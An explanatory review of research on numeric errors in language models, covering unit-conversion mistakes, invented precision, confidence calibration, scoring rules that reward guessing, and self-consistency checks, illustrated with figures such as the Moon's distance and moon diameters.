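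Average accuracy fell from 95 to 86 percent. GPT-4o mini dropped from 97 to 77 percent and GPT-5.2 from 99 to 91, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped only from 100 to 98. Planting a wrong sum lowered average accuracy more, by 18 points. Wrong sums affected larger models much less than small ones, but size helped less with units. Aravindan and Kejriwal also observed that models often corrected a wrong sum but tended not to flag a change of unit.

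The test probably overstates the problem. The restated values were correct, and many of the questions named no unit for the answer. If a question asks how long something takes, 9,600 seconds is an awkward answer, but it equals 160 minutes, which the test would count as right. The drop for GPT-5.2 was also not statistically significant, with only 100 problems per model.

Conversions can also go wrong when a model shares the work with other software. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes a system in which a model reads values from published graphs. One graph showed the square of the quantity needed, so the values had to be converted by taking the square root. Sometimes both the model and the software took the square root, and sometimes neither did. A correctly read value then ended up wrong by a factor of about 100 million.

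The researchers fixed this by having the model report exactly what the graph showed and letting the software convert it once. The error on that paper fell to about 10 percent. The model still sometimes converted values itself, so they also checked whether the values were plausible for the quantity it had named.

A chatbot that looks up the Moon's distance could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If a search tool returns the distance in miles as "238,855", with no unit, and the model assumes the number is in kilometres, it will convert the number to miles and report about 148,400 miles.

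### Which unit to use

Most people who ask how far away the Moon is don't name a unit, so the model has to choose one. If it answers an American in kilometres, the figure is correct, but the reader may have to convert it.

Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, studied which units models choose for users from ten countries. They wrote conversations that hinted at the user's country, for example through a shop's name or a phone number's format. Each conversation ended with a question about a picture, such as how far away something was, and they marked only whether the model chose the local unit.

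After one hint, the best model in each family could name the user's country about 80 percent of the time, and after two it was almost always right. But the models' choice of unit improved much more slowly because they didn't use this information. When prompted to work out the country before answering, the larger models chose the right unit almost as often as they named the right country.

Without any hints, the models leaned towards metric units, even though the country they named most often was the United States. Miao and colleagues found that about 60 percent of the distances in a large collection of web text were metric, so this default only partly reflects the models' training text.

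Using the reader's preferred unit usually helps, but it can make errors more likely. A model may only have to recall the width of an obscure moon in kilometres, but it may also have to convert that figure to give an American reader miles. Giving both units avoids the choice and lets the reader see when the two figures don't match. A program could do the conversion exactly.

### Newer models

Almost all of these results come from small or older models. There seems to be no public test of how well the strongest models of late 2026 convert units, although one would be easy to run because *PyraMathBench* (2026) contains 1,093 unit-conversion questions.

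Related tests suggest that the errors are becoming rarer. In *AI Buckingham* (2026), models had to state the physical dimensions of quantities, for example that a speed is a length divided by a time. The researchers then checked the answers against reference documents and let the models revise them. The newer models had fewer mistakes to correct, so revision raised the success rate by 52.5 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, but by only 15 for GPT-4.1 mini and 2 for GPT-5 mini.

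The strongest models also do very well on much harder physics. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 85.3 percent on a set of quantum field theory problems, and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 98.7 percent. A model that can do this surely knows how many kilometres are in a mile. But in some of their remaining errors, the stronger models gave a well-known textbook result instead of the one the problem called for, or answered with a different quantity. Giving the distance to the Moon as "384,400 miles" would be an error of this kind, because 384,400 is the well-known figure in kilometres.

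Unit errors also persist in astronomy. *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (2026) lists numerical or unit errors among four recurring failures in a sample of answers, but the sample was too selective to show how often they occur. The strongest models probably make unit errors very rarely when giving the Moon's distance in miles, because they can recall that figure directly. A better test would ask them for the widths of Saturn's smaller moons in miles, without any reasoning before the answer.

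## Why do the answers look more exact and more certain than they should?

Converting a rounded figure to another unit can make it look more exact than it is. A model can convert the Moon's distance from "about 400,000 km" and answer "248,548 miles", which looks like a careful measurement even though the last five digits come only from the arithmetic.

### What the digits imply

The significant figures of a number are the digits that show how accurate it is. Zeros at the front don't count, so 0.025 has two. By convention, writers stop at the last digit they are confident in, and readers assume the number is right to within about half a unit in that place. "5,262 km" therefore suggests a value between 5,261.5 and 5,262.5 km.

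JPL gives Ganymede's diameter as 5,262.4 km, give or take 3.4 km, so even "5,262 km" slightly overstates how precisely astronomers know it. "5,260 km" is closer to the convention for significant figures, if the reader takes the final zero as a placeholder.

### Digits that come from a conversion

If the Moon's average distance is given as "about 400,000 km", dividing by 1.609344 converts it to 248,548 miles. To one significant figure, 400,000 km covers everything from 350,000 to 450,000 km, or roughly 217,000 to 280,000 miles. But a reader would take "248,548 miles" to be accurate to within half a mile, a margin about 60,000 times narrower than that of the rounded figure. The actual average is 238,855 miles, so the converted figure is wrong by almost 9,700 miles, although the arithmetic was correct.

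The usual advice, to give the converted figure as many significant figures as the original, works badly when the converted number starts with a small digit, because rounding can then remove a large share of it. Here it would give 200,000 miles, which is 16 percent too low. "About 250,000 miles," with two significant figures, is a better answer.

A reader can often spot these digits by converting back. 248,548 miles is 399,999 km, which is suspiciously close to a round number.

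### Digits that the model guesses

A model may also have learned only part of an answer and guess the rest. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked ChatGPT several times when Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born. The answers were all full dates, including March 22, May 19 and August 15, 1958. Bils was born on December 1, 1958, so the model had the year right but was guessing the day and month, when it could have answered just "1958".

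Asking the model to answer only if it knows doesn't always help. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew it. In three attempts it answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in the autumn.

"Ganymede is 5,262.417 km across" would be the same kind of error, because the first digits are correct and the last ones are invented. Guessed digits often change when someone repeats the question, while digits from a conversion stay the same if the model starts from the same figure and calculates correctly.

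### Too many digits and too much confidence

Too many digits and too much confidence are separate errors, and an answer can have one without the other. "I think Ganymede is 5,262.417 km across, but I'm not certain" is suitably cautious, but the three digits after the decimal point are invented. "Ganymede is definitely about 5,600 km across" has only two significant figures, but it states a wrong value with far too much confidence.

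The digits in an answer suggest a range, and the confidence is the probability that the true value lies in it. A tester can measure confidence separately by asking the model for ranges that should contain the true value with a given probability, such as 90 percent. The model is well calibrated if these ranges contain the true value 90 percent of the time.

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked three small commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to give ranges at several levels of confidence. Their test, FermiEval, uses rough-estimate questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, and they set aside 500 of these for testing. One question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Only the power of ten counts, so the reference answer is 13, meaning 10¹³.

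The ranges that should have contained the true answer 99 percent of the time contained it about 65 percent of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level barely changed how often the ranges contained the answer. For GPT-4o mini, the 90 percent ranges contained it 63 percent of the time, the 95 percent ranges 59 percent and the 99 percent ranges 64 percent.

Epstein and colleagues propose that a model uses only part of its own uncertainty when it answers. In their account, what the model has learned supports a wide spread of possible answers, but each reply draws on a slice containing only a share β of the total probability. A range that covers 99 percent of the slice therefore covers only 0.99β of the full spread. If β is 0.65, the model's 90 percent ranges would contain the right answer 59 percent of the time and its 99 percent ranges 64 percent of the time, so the success rate levels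 off well below the stated confidence.

This fits the plateau, but Epstein and colleagues introduce the idea as an assumption, and simpler explanations fit too. For example, a model might write ranges of about the same width whatever confidence level the prompt asks for. The calculation also depends on the full spread being accurate, which it won't be if the model has learned something false.

The probabilities GPT-4o mini assigned to different answers reflected its uncertainty better than the ranges it gave. When the researchers built ranges from those probabilities, the 90 percent ranges contained the true value 85 percent of the time, and the 99 percent ranges contained it 90 percent of the time.

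### Widening the ranges

The researchers also corrected the ranges with a statistical method called conformal prediction. It uses a separate set of n questions with known answers. For each one, they calculated how far the true value y lay outside the model's range, which runs from L to U:

miss = max(L − y, y − U)

The miss is negative if the true value lies inside the range. For a target of 99 percent and n questions, the method sorts the misses from smallest to largest and takes the one in position 0.99 × (n + 1), rounded up, which is the 496th for 500 questions. It then moves both ends of every new range outward by that amount.

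This brought all three models close to their targets. It also improved a score that penalises both wide ranges and misses. At the 99 percent level, the average penalty fell from 293 to 119.

The correction works on average for questions like those in the calibration set, but it doesn't show which answers are doubtful, because every range gets the same extra width. If the correction were a factor of ten in each direction, the range for the Moon's distance would run from 38,440 to 3,844,000 km, even for a model that had the exact figure. Anyone using the method for planetary figures would need to calibrate it on planetary figures, probably with famous and obscure ones separated.

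### Newer models

*QuantSightBench* (2026) asked models to forecast numbers and give ranges that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google beat their predecessors, but no model reached 90 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained the true value 79.1 percent of the time, Grok 4's 76.4 percent and GPT-5.4's 75.3 percent.

Results were much worse in *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026), which asked eight models to predict how well algorithms would perform. GPT-5's ranges succeeded 15.4 percent of the time, Gemini 3's 13.0 percent and Claude's 39.4 percent, compared with 36.5 percent for ranges chosen at random. The models' ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the true ones and still often missed, so many must have been in the wrong place.

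Forecasting and estimating are harder than recalling the width of Ganymede. These tests show that models can misjudge their own uncertainty about numbers, but not how often they do so with well-known facts.

### Why a model might learn to guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that developers reward this behaviour. Some errors are likely when a model first learns to predict text, even if the text contains no errors. For example, a model can't use other birthdays to work out one that appears only once in its training text. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once, their theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

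The theory gives no such minimum for facts that appear many times, like the Moon's distance, and Kalai and colleagues note that models seldom get those wrong.

Further training could teach a model to say "I don't know". But most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined used this kind of scoring.

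Right-or-wrong grading rewards exactness as well as guessing. "September 30" might earn a point on a question about a birthday, while "sometime in autumn" usually can't.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, with 20.6 percent of the questions correct to 16.0 percent, but it also got 76.8 percent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 20.8 percent wrong and declined to answer most of the questions. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini did slightly better, with 21.8 percent correct to o4-mini's 20.2 percent.

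### How large should the penalty be?

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with a probability p of being right can expect this score from answering:

expected score = p − (1 − p)L

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero, which means p > L / (1 + L). To make a model answer only when its confidence is above some threshold t, the tester sets L / (1 + L) equal to t and solves for L:

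L = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. At 80 percent confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70 percent, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. At exactly 75 percent, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, and the 2026 version corrects it to 3.

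The AA-Omniscience index subtracts one point for an error, so it rewards answering when a model is more than 50 percent sure. A model that is 99 percent sure of the Moon's distance should answer unless the penalty is above 99 points. Even severe penalties would therefore leave most answers about well-known numbers unchanged.

Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adapt to it. They tested this on four models, using all the SimpleQA questions. They also tried a check in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The table shows average scores.

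| Model | Usual scoring | Usual scoring, with check | Stated penalty of 1 | Stated penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced errors in every model, but it also removed some correct answers. A developer would adopt it when using the stated penalty but not when looking only at the usual score.

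Even though the prompt stated the scoring, all four models scored below zero without the check, whether the penalty was 3 or 9 points. They would have done better by answering nothing. This is direct evidence of overconfidence in factual recall, though SimpleQA's questions are far more obscure than a question about the Moon's distance.

### Objections

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100 percent, even with better models and web search, because some questions have no available answer. When a search finds nothing, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess. OpenAI also argues that these errors are avoidable, because a model can abstain.

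The experiment shows which behaviour each scoring system would favour, but not how much the scores influenced companies to train models that guess. GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4 abstained on most SimpleQA questions, so some developers evidently accepted lower accuracy in return for fewer errors.

Separate evidence suggests that later training can harm calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after learning to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. These measurements don't show that benchmark scores caused the decline.

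The theory also defines error narrowly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defines a fact as something that belongs to the kind of documents the model learned from, even if it is false. By that definition, a model that repeats the popular figure of 225 million km for the average distance to Mars makes no error, although the literal average is about 253 million km. The 2025 version separates true statements from false ones, but its proofs assume that the training text contains no falsehoods.

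For numbers, the most serious gap is that the scoring ignores the size of an error, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model that gives Ganymede's diameter as 5,622 km loses as much as one that gives 50 km. Scoring also does little to explain invented decimals, since graders with a tolerance accept them but give no extra credit for them. More likely, the model is imitating tables that list figures to that many places.

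Finally, people rarely say how sure a chatbot should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests that don't state a penalty for wrong answers are closer to ordinary use.

### What the reader can see

A guessed "25 km" looks the same to a reader as a well-remembered one, and adding a warning may not be enough. Kalai and colleagues argue that withholding a doubtful answer can be better, particularly for users who disregard low-confidence warnings, but they don't measure how common such users are. None of the experiments described here tested whether readers trust an exact figure more than a rounded one or check it less often. Invented digits could plausibly do harm, but these studies don't show how much.

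A warning can also be too vague to act on. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) gives the example "probably March 10, 1879". A reader can't tell whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt. Answering "1879" avoids this problem by including only the part the model has high confidence in.

### Giving a coarser answer

Yona and colleagues had already tried this in 2024 with Google's PaLM 2 models. They built GRANOLA-EQ, a set of 12,452 questions with correct answers at several levels of detail. For a person's birthplace, the answers might be a town, a county and a country. A grader can then give credit for a broad answer and more for a detailed one.

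They also had a model answer each question several times and then write down what the answers had in common. For Bils, this gives "1958". Accepting broader answers raised measured accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points with this method, but by only about 5 points with ordinary answers, because there the models nearly always gave a detailed answer, right or wrong.

Some of the gain may come from luck, since broad answers are easier to guess. Yona and colleagues note that a model could answer "Russia" just because a person's name sounds Russian.

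Sampling many answers for every question is also slow. Ellinger and Groh trained models to give the broader answer directly. They used four open models with 1.2 to 31 billion parameters and asked each one when and where 1,640 prominent people were born and died. The training worked as follows:

1. The model answered each question 20 times.
2. A program found the most detailed date or place that at least 16 of the answers supported.
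3. The researchers rewrote the model's own answers to give only that much detail. If the answers had too little in common, the target became "I don't know".
4. They trained the model on these targets.

They added training examples from GRANOLA-EQ on other subjects, such as who founded a company. For each one, they chose the most detailed answer that the model could reliably tell apart from 20 wrong ones.

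To score the results, Ellinger and Groh gave a wrong answer −1, an abstention 0 and a correct answer a value G between 0 and 1. G depends on how much the answer narrows down the possibilities:

G = log(initial range / range after the answer) / log(initial range / narrowest range)

For dates, the initial range is 1,000 years and the narrowest is one day. A correct day scores 1, a correct year about 0.54 and a correct century about 0.18. These are the results for dates, with the scores multiplied by 100:

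| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after | Score before | Score after | Score with one fixed level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 13.8% | 56.0% | −73.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38.4% | 69.5% | −23.8 | 29.6 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.0% | 70.1% | 20.0 | 37.5 | 29.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0% | 62.6% | −2.6 | 15.5 | 29.9 |

The last column shows the results when a program shortens every date from the untrained model to the same level of precision, such as the year. This is a demanding comparison because the researchers chose the best level after seeing the test results. Training clearly beat this method for Ministral and Qwen, and barely beat it for LFM. For Gemma, the largest model, dropping the day and month would have worked better than training.

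For places, training raised the scores of the three smaller models but slightly lowered Gemma's. On new kinds of questions, all four models tended to give broader answers when the untrained model had been less sure, as intended, but Gemma also replaced many abstentions with wrong answers.

Agreement among 20 answers doesn't make them true, either. The chemist Harold Urey was born in 1893, but Gemma gave 1898 all 20 times and still gave that year after training. The method removes digits that vary between answers, so it leaves in place any error the model repeats consistently.

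### What this would mean for a moon's diameter

Ellinger and Groh trained their models mainly on dates and places, so applying the method to diameters is an extrapolation. Suppose a model gives 20 answers for the diameter of Telesto, which is about 25 km across, and 17 of them, such as 22, 24, 25 and 28 km, lie between 20 and 30 km. These answers support "between 20 and 30 km". If nearly all the answers for Ganymede are 5,262 km, the model should keep all four digits.

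The scoring formula also applies here. If the initial range is 10,000 km and the narrowest is 1 km, a correct answer to the nearest kilometre scores 1, and a correct 10 km range scores log(1,000) / log(10,000) = 0.75. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

| Moon | Chance that the exact figure is right | Expected score, exact figure | Chance that the 10 km range is right | Expected score, 10 km range |
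|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganymede | 90% | 0.80 | 99% | 0.73 |
| Telesto | 50% | 0.00 | 95% | 0.66 |

The model should give the exact figure for Ganymede and the range for Telesto. A real system would need to adjust its levels of detail to the size of the moon, because a 10 km range is very precise for Ganymede but covers 40 percent of Telesto's width. Fixed boundaries also put answers that nearly agree, such as 29 and 31 km, into different ranges. Answering "about 30 km" would avoid this.

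Rounding too much also makes an answer less useful. "Between 5,000 and 6,000 km" is correct for the diameters of both Ganymede and Titan, so a reader can't use it to work out which moon is wider.

### Models that give too few digits

Stronger models don't always write more digits. *MaterialFigBENCH* (Yoshitake, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI models on 137 university materials science problems that require reading a figure. One problem is to find the greatest load that a metal cylinder can bear. The calculation is 450 N/mm² × 128.7 mm² = 57,915 newtons, and the graders wanted three significant figures.

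GPT-4o typically answered 57,915 newtons, which the graders marked correct because it rounds to the right three digits. The more advanced o1 and GPT-5 used more digits in their intermediate steps but rounded their answers to two digits (58 kilonewtons), and the graders marked all eight attempts wrong. Excessive rounding also caused errors on a few other problems.

Yoshitake and colleagues suggest that the stronger models may round to appear correct more often. This is a guess, and most of the evidence comes from this one problem. The models were also calculating from a graph rather than recalling a fact. Still, the evidence counts against the idea that models always add digits as they improve.

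The 450 was read off a curve, so the last two digits of "57,915" are invented precision. That answer still earned full marks, while "58 kilonewtons", which differs from it by 0.15 percent, earned none. Training a model to do well on this test would teach it to write too many digits.

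## Can a model catch its own wrong figures?

If a model writes that Ganymede is 5,622 km across, the easiest check is to ask it again. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong. Matching answers can also be wrong, because a model can repeat an error every time, as Gemma did with Harold Urey's birth year.

A developer can also ask the model related questions, ask how sure it is, or read its activations. These methods need no outside source, so they work even for facts that no database covers.

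### Asking again

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, turned repeated asking into a procedure for OpenAI's GPT-3:

1. The model writes a passage about a subject.
2. It writes 20 more passages from the same prompt, with the temperature set to 1 so that they vary.
3. A language model judges whether each of the 20 supports a given sentence in the original. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5.
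4. The average is the sentence's score. A score near 1 suggests that the model made the sentence up.

SelfCheckGPT assumes that answers to the same prompt vary more when the model invents a fact than when it has learned one. On 238 passages, the method identified false sentences better than GPT-3's own token probabilities did.

A year later, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compared answers by meaning instead of wording. Their method samples ten answers, groups those that mean the same thing and calculates how spread out the groups are:

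entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over all groups)

Here p is the share of answers in a group. These invented answers to "How wide is Telesto?" (the correct figure is about 25 km) show how it works.

| Ten answers | Entropy |
|---|---|
| "25 km" ten times | 0 |
| "20 km" ten times | 0 |
| "25 km" five times, "20 km" three times, "30 km" twice | 1.03 |
| Ten different figures | 2.30 |

The AUROC is a common measure of how well such a score works. It is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, as when it answers "20 km" ten times.

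Grouping the answers correctly is also hard. In one of their examples, the software put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups and reported uncertainty where there was none. It could make the same mistake with "5,262 km" and "about 5,260 km". For figures, a program could convert all the answers to one unit and group those within a set tolerance of each other.

### A vote of nine

Developers also use repeated answers to choose one, usually by taking the most common. Researchers call this self-consistency. Suppose a model wavers between 25 km and 20 km for Telesto, and each of nine independent samples has a probability p of being right. The majority is right if at least five samples are:

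P(majority right) = sum over k = 5 to 9 of C(9, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ

C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of nine. The result depends heavily on whether the wrong answers agree with each other. In the last column every wrong answer is different, so two right answers are enough to win.

| Chance that one sample is right | Vote is right, one rival value | Vote is right, wrong answers all different |
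|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 99.6% |
| 40% | 27% | 93% |
| 20% | 2% | 56% |

When a model's samples split between the correct figure and a single wrong one, majority voting favors whichever figure the model already gives more often. If each sample has a 40 percent chance of being correct, the vote is right less often than a single sample, and taking more samples lowers its accuracy further. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered accuracy on most of the hard science problems in a test of small models.

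The split between the votes is still informative when the winning value is wrong. If the model gives the right value in 40 percent of its samples, all nine samples give the wrong one only about 1 percent of the time, so a developer who checks the split will nearly always see some disagreement. But if the model gives the wrong value, 20 km, in 99 percent of its samples, all nine agree on it 91 percent of the time, and the developer sees no sign of the error.

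### When the errors agree

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected errors of this stable kind in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called a model's top answer a self-consistent error if it was wrong and 15 samples all had the same meaning as it. On science questions, semantic entropy detected Llama 3.1 8B's other errors with an AUROC of 0.88, and its self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.46.

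Part of the drop follows from the definition, because a method that looks for disagreement can't find any among identical answers. The other methods got worse too, which is more worrying. Probes trained on the models' activations scored 0.86 to 0.96 on the varying errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on the self-consistent ones, so the two kinds of error differ inside the model as well as in its text. Larger models made fewer varying errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

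A second model can help because it often makes different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B was consistently wrong. Adding a probe on a second model's activations raised the scores on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. This may help less with a popular figure, because two models trained on the same web pages will probably both give 225 million km as the average distance to Mars.

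Newer models can also repeat a wrong answer when asked again. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 trivia questions and sampled three extra answers to each. DeepSeek got nine questions wrong, and for four of them all three extra answers matched the wrong one. Claude got eight wrong, and the same happened for two of them.

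Thinking helps models recall facts, but it may also make their errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models on five sets of maths and multiple-choice problems, switching thinking on and off while keeping the weights the same. With thinking on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on one maths set, the chance of a match rose from 38 to 51 percent.

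Thinking also made errors rarer, so a vote could go wrong on fewer problems. Althoubi tested reasoning rather than recall, so it is unclear whether a model that thinks about Telesto would settle on one wrong diameter in the same way.

### Asking in another form

A tester can reword a question or restate its quantities instead of repeating it word for word. A model that can solve the problem should give the same answer to every version.

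Atta-Duncan compared these checks on 120 word problems, using the same five open systems as in the unit tests. Each check took three calls per problem:

- Resampling asked the original question three times.
- Paraphrasing used the original and two other wordings, with the same numbers and units.
- Restating used the original, a version with fractions, and a version with smaller units or percentages.

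The experiment took 9,000 calls in total. Any disagreement among the three answers counted as a warning. Paraphrasing and restating were each tested in 1,200 trials. Paraphrasing gave 15 warnings, all false alarms. Restating gave 122, of which one caught an error and the rest were false alarms.

In each false alarm the chosen answer was right, so at least one of the other answers must have been wrong or unreadable. Restating the quantities therefore seems to have caused far more errors than it exposed. This fits Mistral Small 4's trouble with converted units.

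The problems were too easy to show which check catches more errors. Whenever all three answers agreed, they were correct, which left almost no errors to catch. But the false alarms matter for planetary figures, where errors are also rare. If a model gives Telesto's diameter as 25 km in one reply and 20 miles in another, the kilometre figure may be correct and the conversion wrong.

### Asking check questions

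Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model question its own draft:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers them, in the better versions of the method without seeing the draft.
4. It revises the draft to fit the answers.

Hiding the draft matters because models tend to repeat a mistake that is already in their input. In one example, a model listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where Clinton was born, it answered Chicago.

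The researchers tested the method on Llama 65B with questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?". The share of correct names rose from 17 to 36 percent, mostly because the model removed names. Wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per list on average, but right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. The method did better on short factual questions with several answers, where a combined score for accuracy and completeness rose from 0.39 to 0.48 and the model also found more of the correct answers.

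A short reference answer gives a model less to check. If the draft is "Ganymede is 5,622 km across", asking how wide Ganymede is only resamples the answer. Asking for the radius is better. A model that answers 2,631 km has contradicted its draft, since doubling that gives 5,262 km. This works only if the model learned the correct radius and doesn't get it by halving the wrong diameter.

### Asking how sure the model is

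A simpler check is to ask the model how confident it is, as a percentage. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models gave an average confidence of 88 percent but were right 79 percent of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. If this holds for moons, a model will be overconfident about the diameter of Telesto, a small moon of Saturn, and underconfident about the diameter of our own Moon.

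In one of their tests, the model predicts the age at which a person will die, given the person's sex and current age, and estimates the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables give the true probability. For predictions within one year, the models' estimates averaged 34 percent, while the true figure was about 10 percent. Over the whole test, models trained to reason came close, with an average estimate of 53.5 percent against a true 54.2. As in FermiEval, models without that training were overconfident, with an average estimate of 66.5 percent against a true 52.8.

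An overconfident model can still be useful if it is less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, confidence stated along with the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Claude. Agreement among extra samples scored only 0.77 and 0.79, although it took three more calls. These figures are rough because each model made only eight or nine errors.

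The wording of the request also affected the stated confidence. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers in equivalent ways, such as asking for the chance of being wrong instead of right, 4 to 9 percent of the answers crossed an 80 percent confidence threshold. Some apparent overconfidence came from the answer key, which credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, so the correct answer, eight, was marked as an error.

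Models are also more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models a multiple-choice question with an answer, placed either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, depending on how the researchers asked.

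One suggested remedy is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking for a rating. This brought the model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy, but lowering every rating by the same amount would do that too, without showing which answers are wrong. The experiment also put all four options in the model's turn, including ones it would not have chosen, so the effect on freely written answers may differ.

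*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B wrongly expressed certainty most often when it rated its confidence with a number. The model was given short puzzles, such as one about a pencil in a red, white or blue box. If the pencil isn't in the white box, it might be in the blue one or the red one. In uncertain cases like this, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14 percent of the time when it answered in words such as "is" or "might", 27 percent when it could answer "I don't know", and 80 percent when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

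This may not contradict the good results for stated percentages on trivia, because Qwen3-4B is a small model that answered without thinking, and the puzzles tested logic rather than memory. The researchers also counted only a 5 as certain, so the test doesn't show whether finer scores would have ranked the answers better. A developer would have to test numeric ratings on the model and kind of figure in question before relying on them.

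### Signals inside the model

A developer with access to a model's activations can look there for signs of its confidence instead of relying on what the model writes. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) traced where a stated confidence comes from by altering activations and blocking the flow of information between tokens. The model formed an estimate of its confidence while it was answering, stored it at the position just after the answer and retrieved it when asked. The estimate also contained information that the token probabilities didn't.

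*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that activations at that position predicted, better than the model's stated confidence, how it would respond when later told to verify its answer. This signal may partly explain why models in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) judged their chances of being right slightly better after answering than before.

Such signals do not always affect what the model writes. Mazzaccara and colleagues found 20 internal features in Qwen3-4B that promote words like "might". Strengthening them corrected 32 of 34 answers that had wrongly expressed certainty in words, but only 1 of 241 wrong numeric ratings. The model's probability of writing "5" was already so high that strengthening the features made almost no difference.

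### Does a model know what it doesn't know?

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers, so a model couldn't simply defend an answer it had just given. The last column can be calculated from the others and the models' overall accuracy.

| Model | Claimed to know | Wrong when it claimed to know | Wrong when it claimed not to | Share of all errors flagged |
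|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 4% | 18% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 12% | 46% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96% | 7% | 23% | 12% |

All three models were three to four times as likely to be wrong when they claimed not to know the answer, so these claims help predict errors. But the models made no such claim for at least half of their errors, and most of the answers that Claude flagged as unknown were right.

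Small open models did much worse, but training helped. Park and colleagues made many slightly altered copies of a model and moved its weights towards the copies that answered correctly and accurately judged what they knew. This raised the AUROC of three Qwen models to about 0.75.

A model could pass this test by noticing that a question looks obscure. To rule that out, the researchers taught one model facts about invented events before the training, which used only ordinary trivia. Its judgements about the invented facts improved too, which suggests it was drawing on its own memory.

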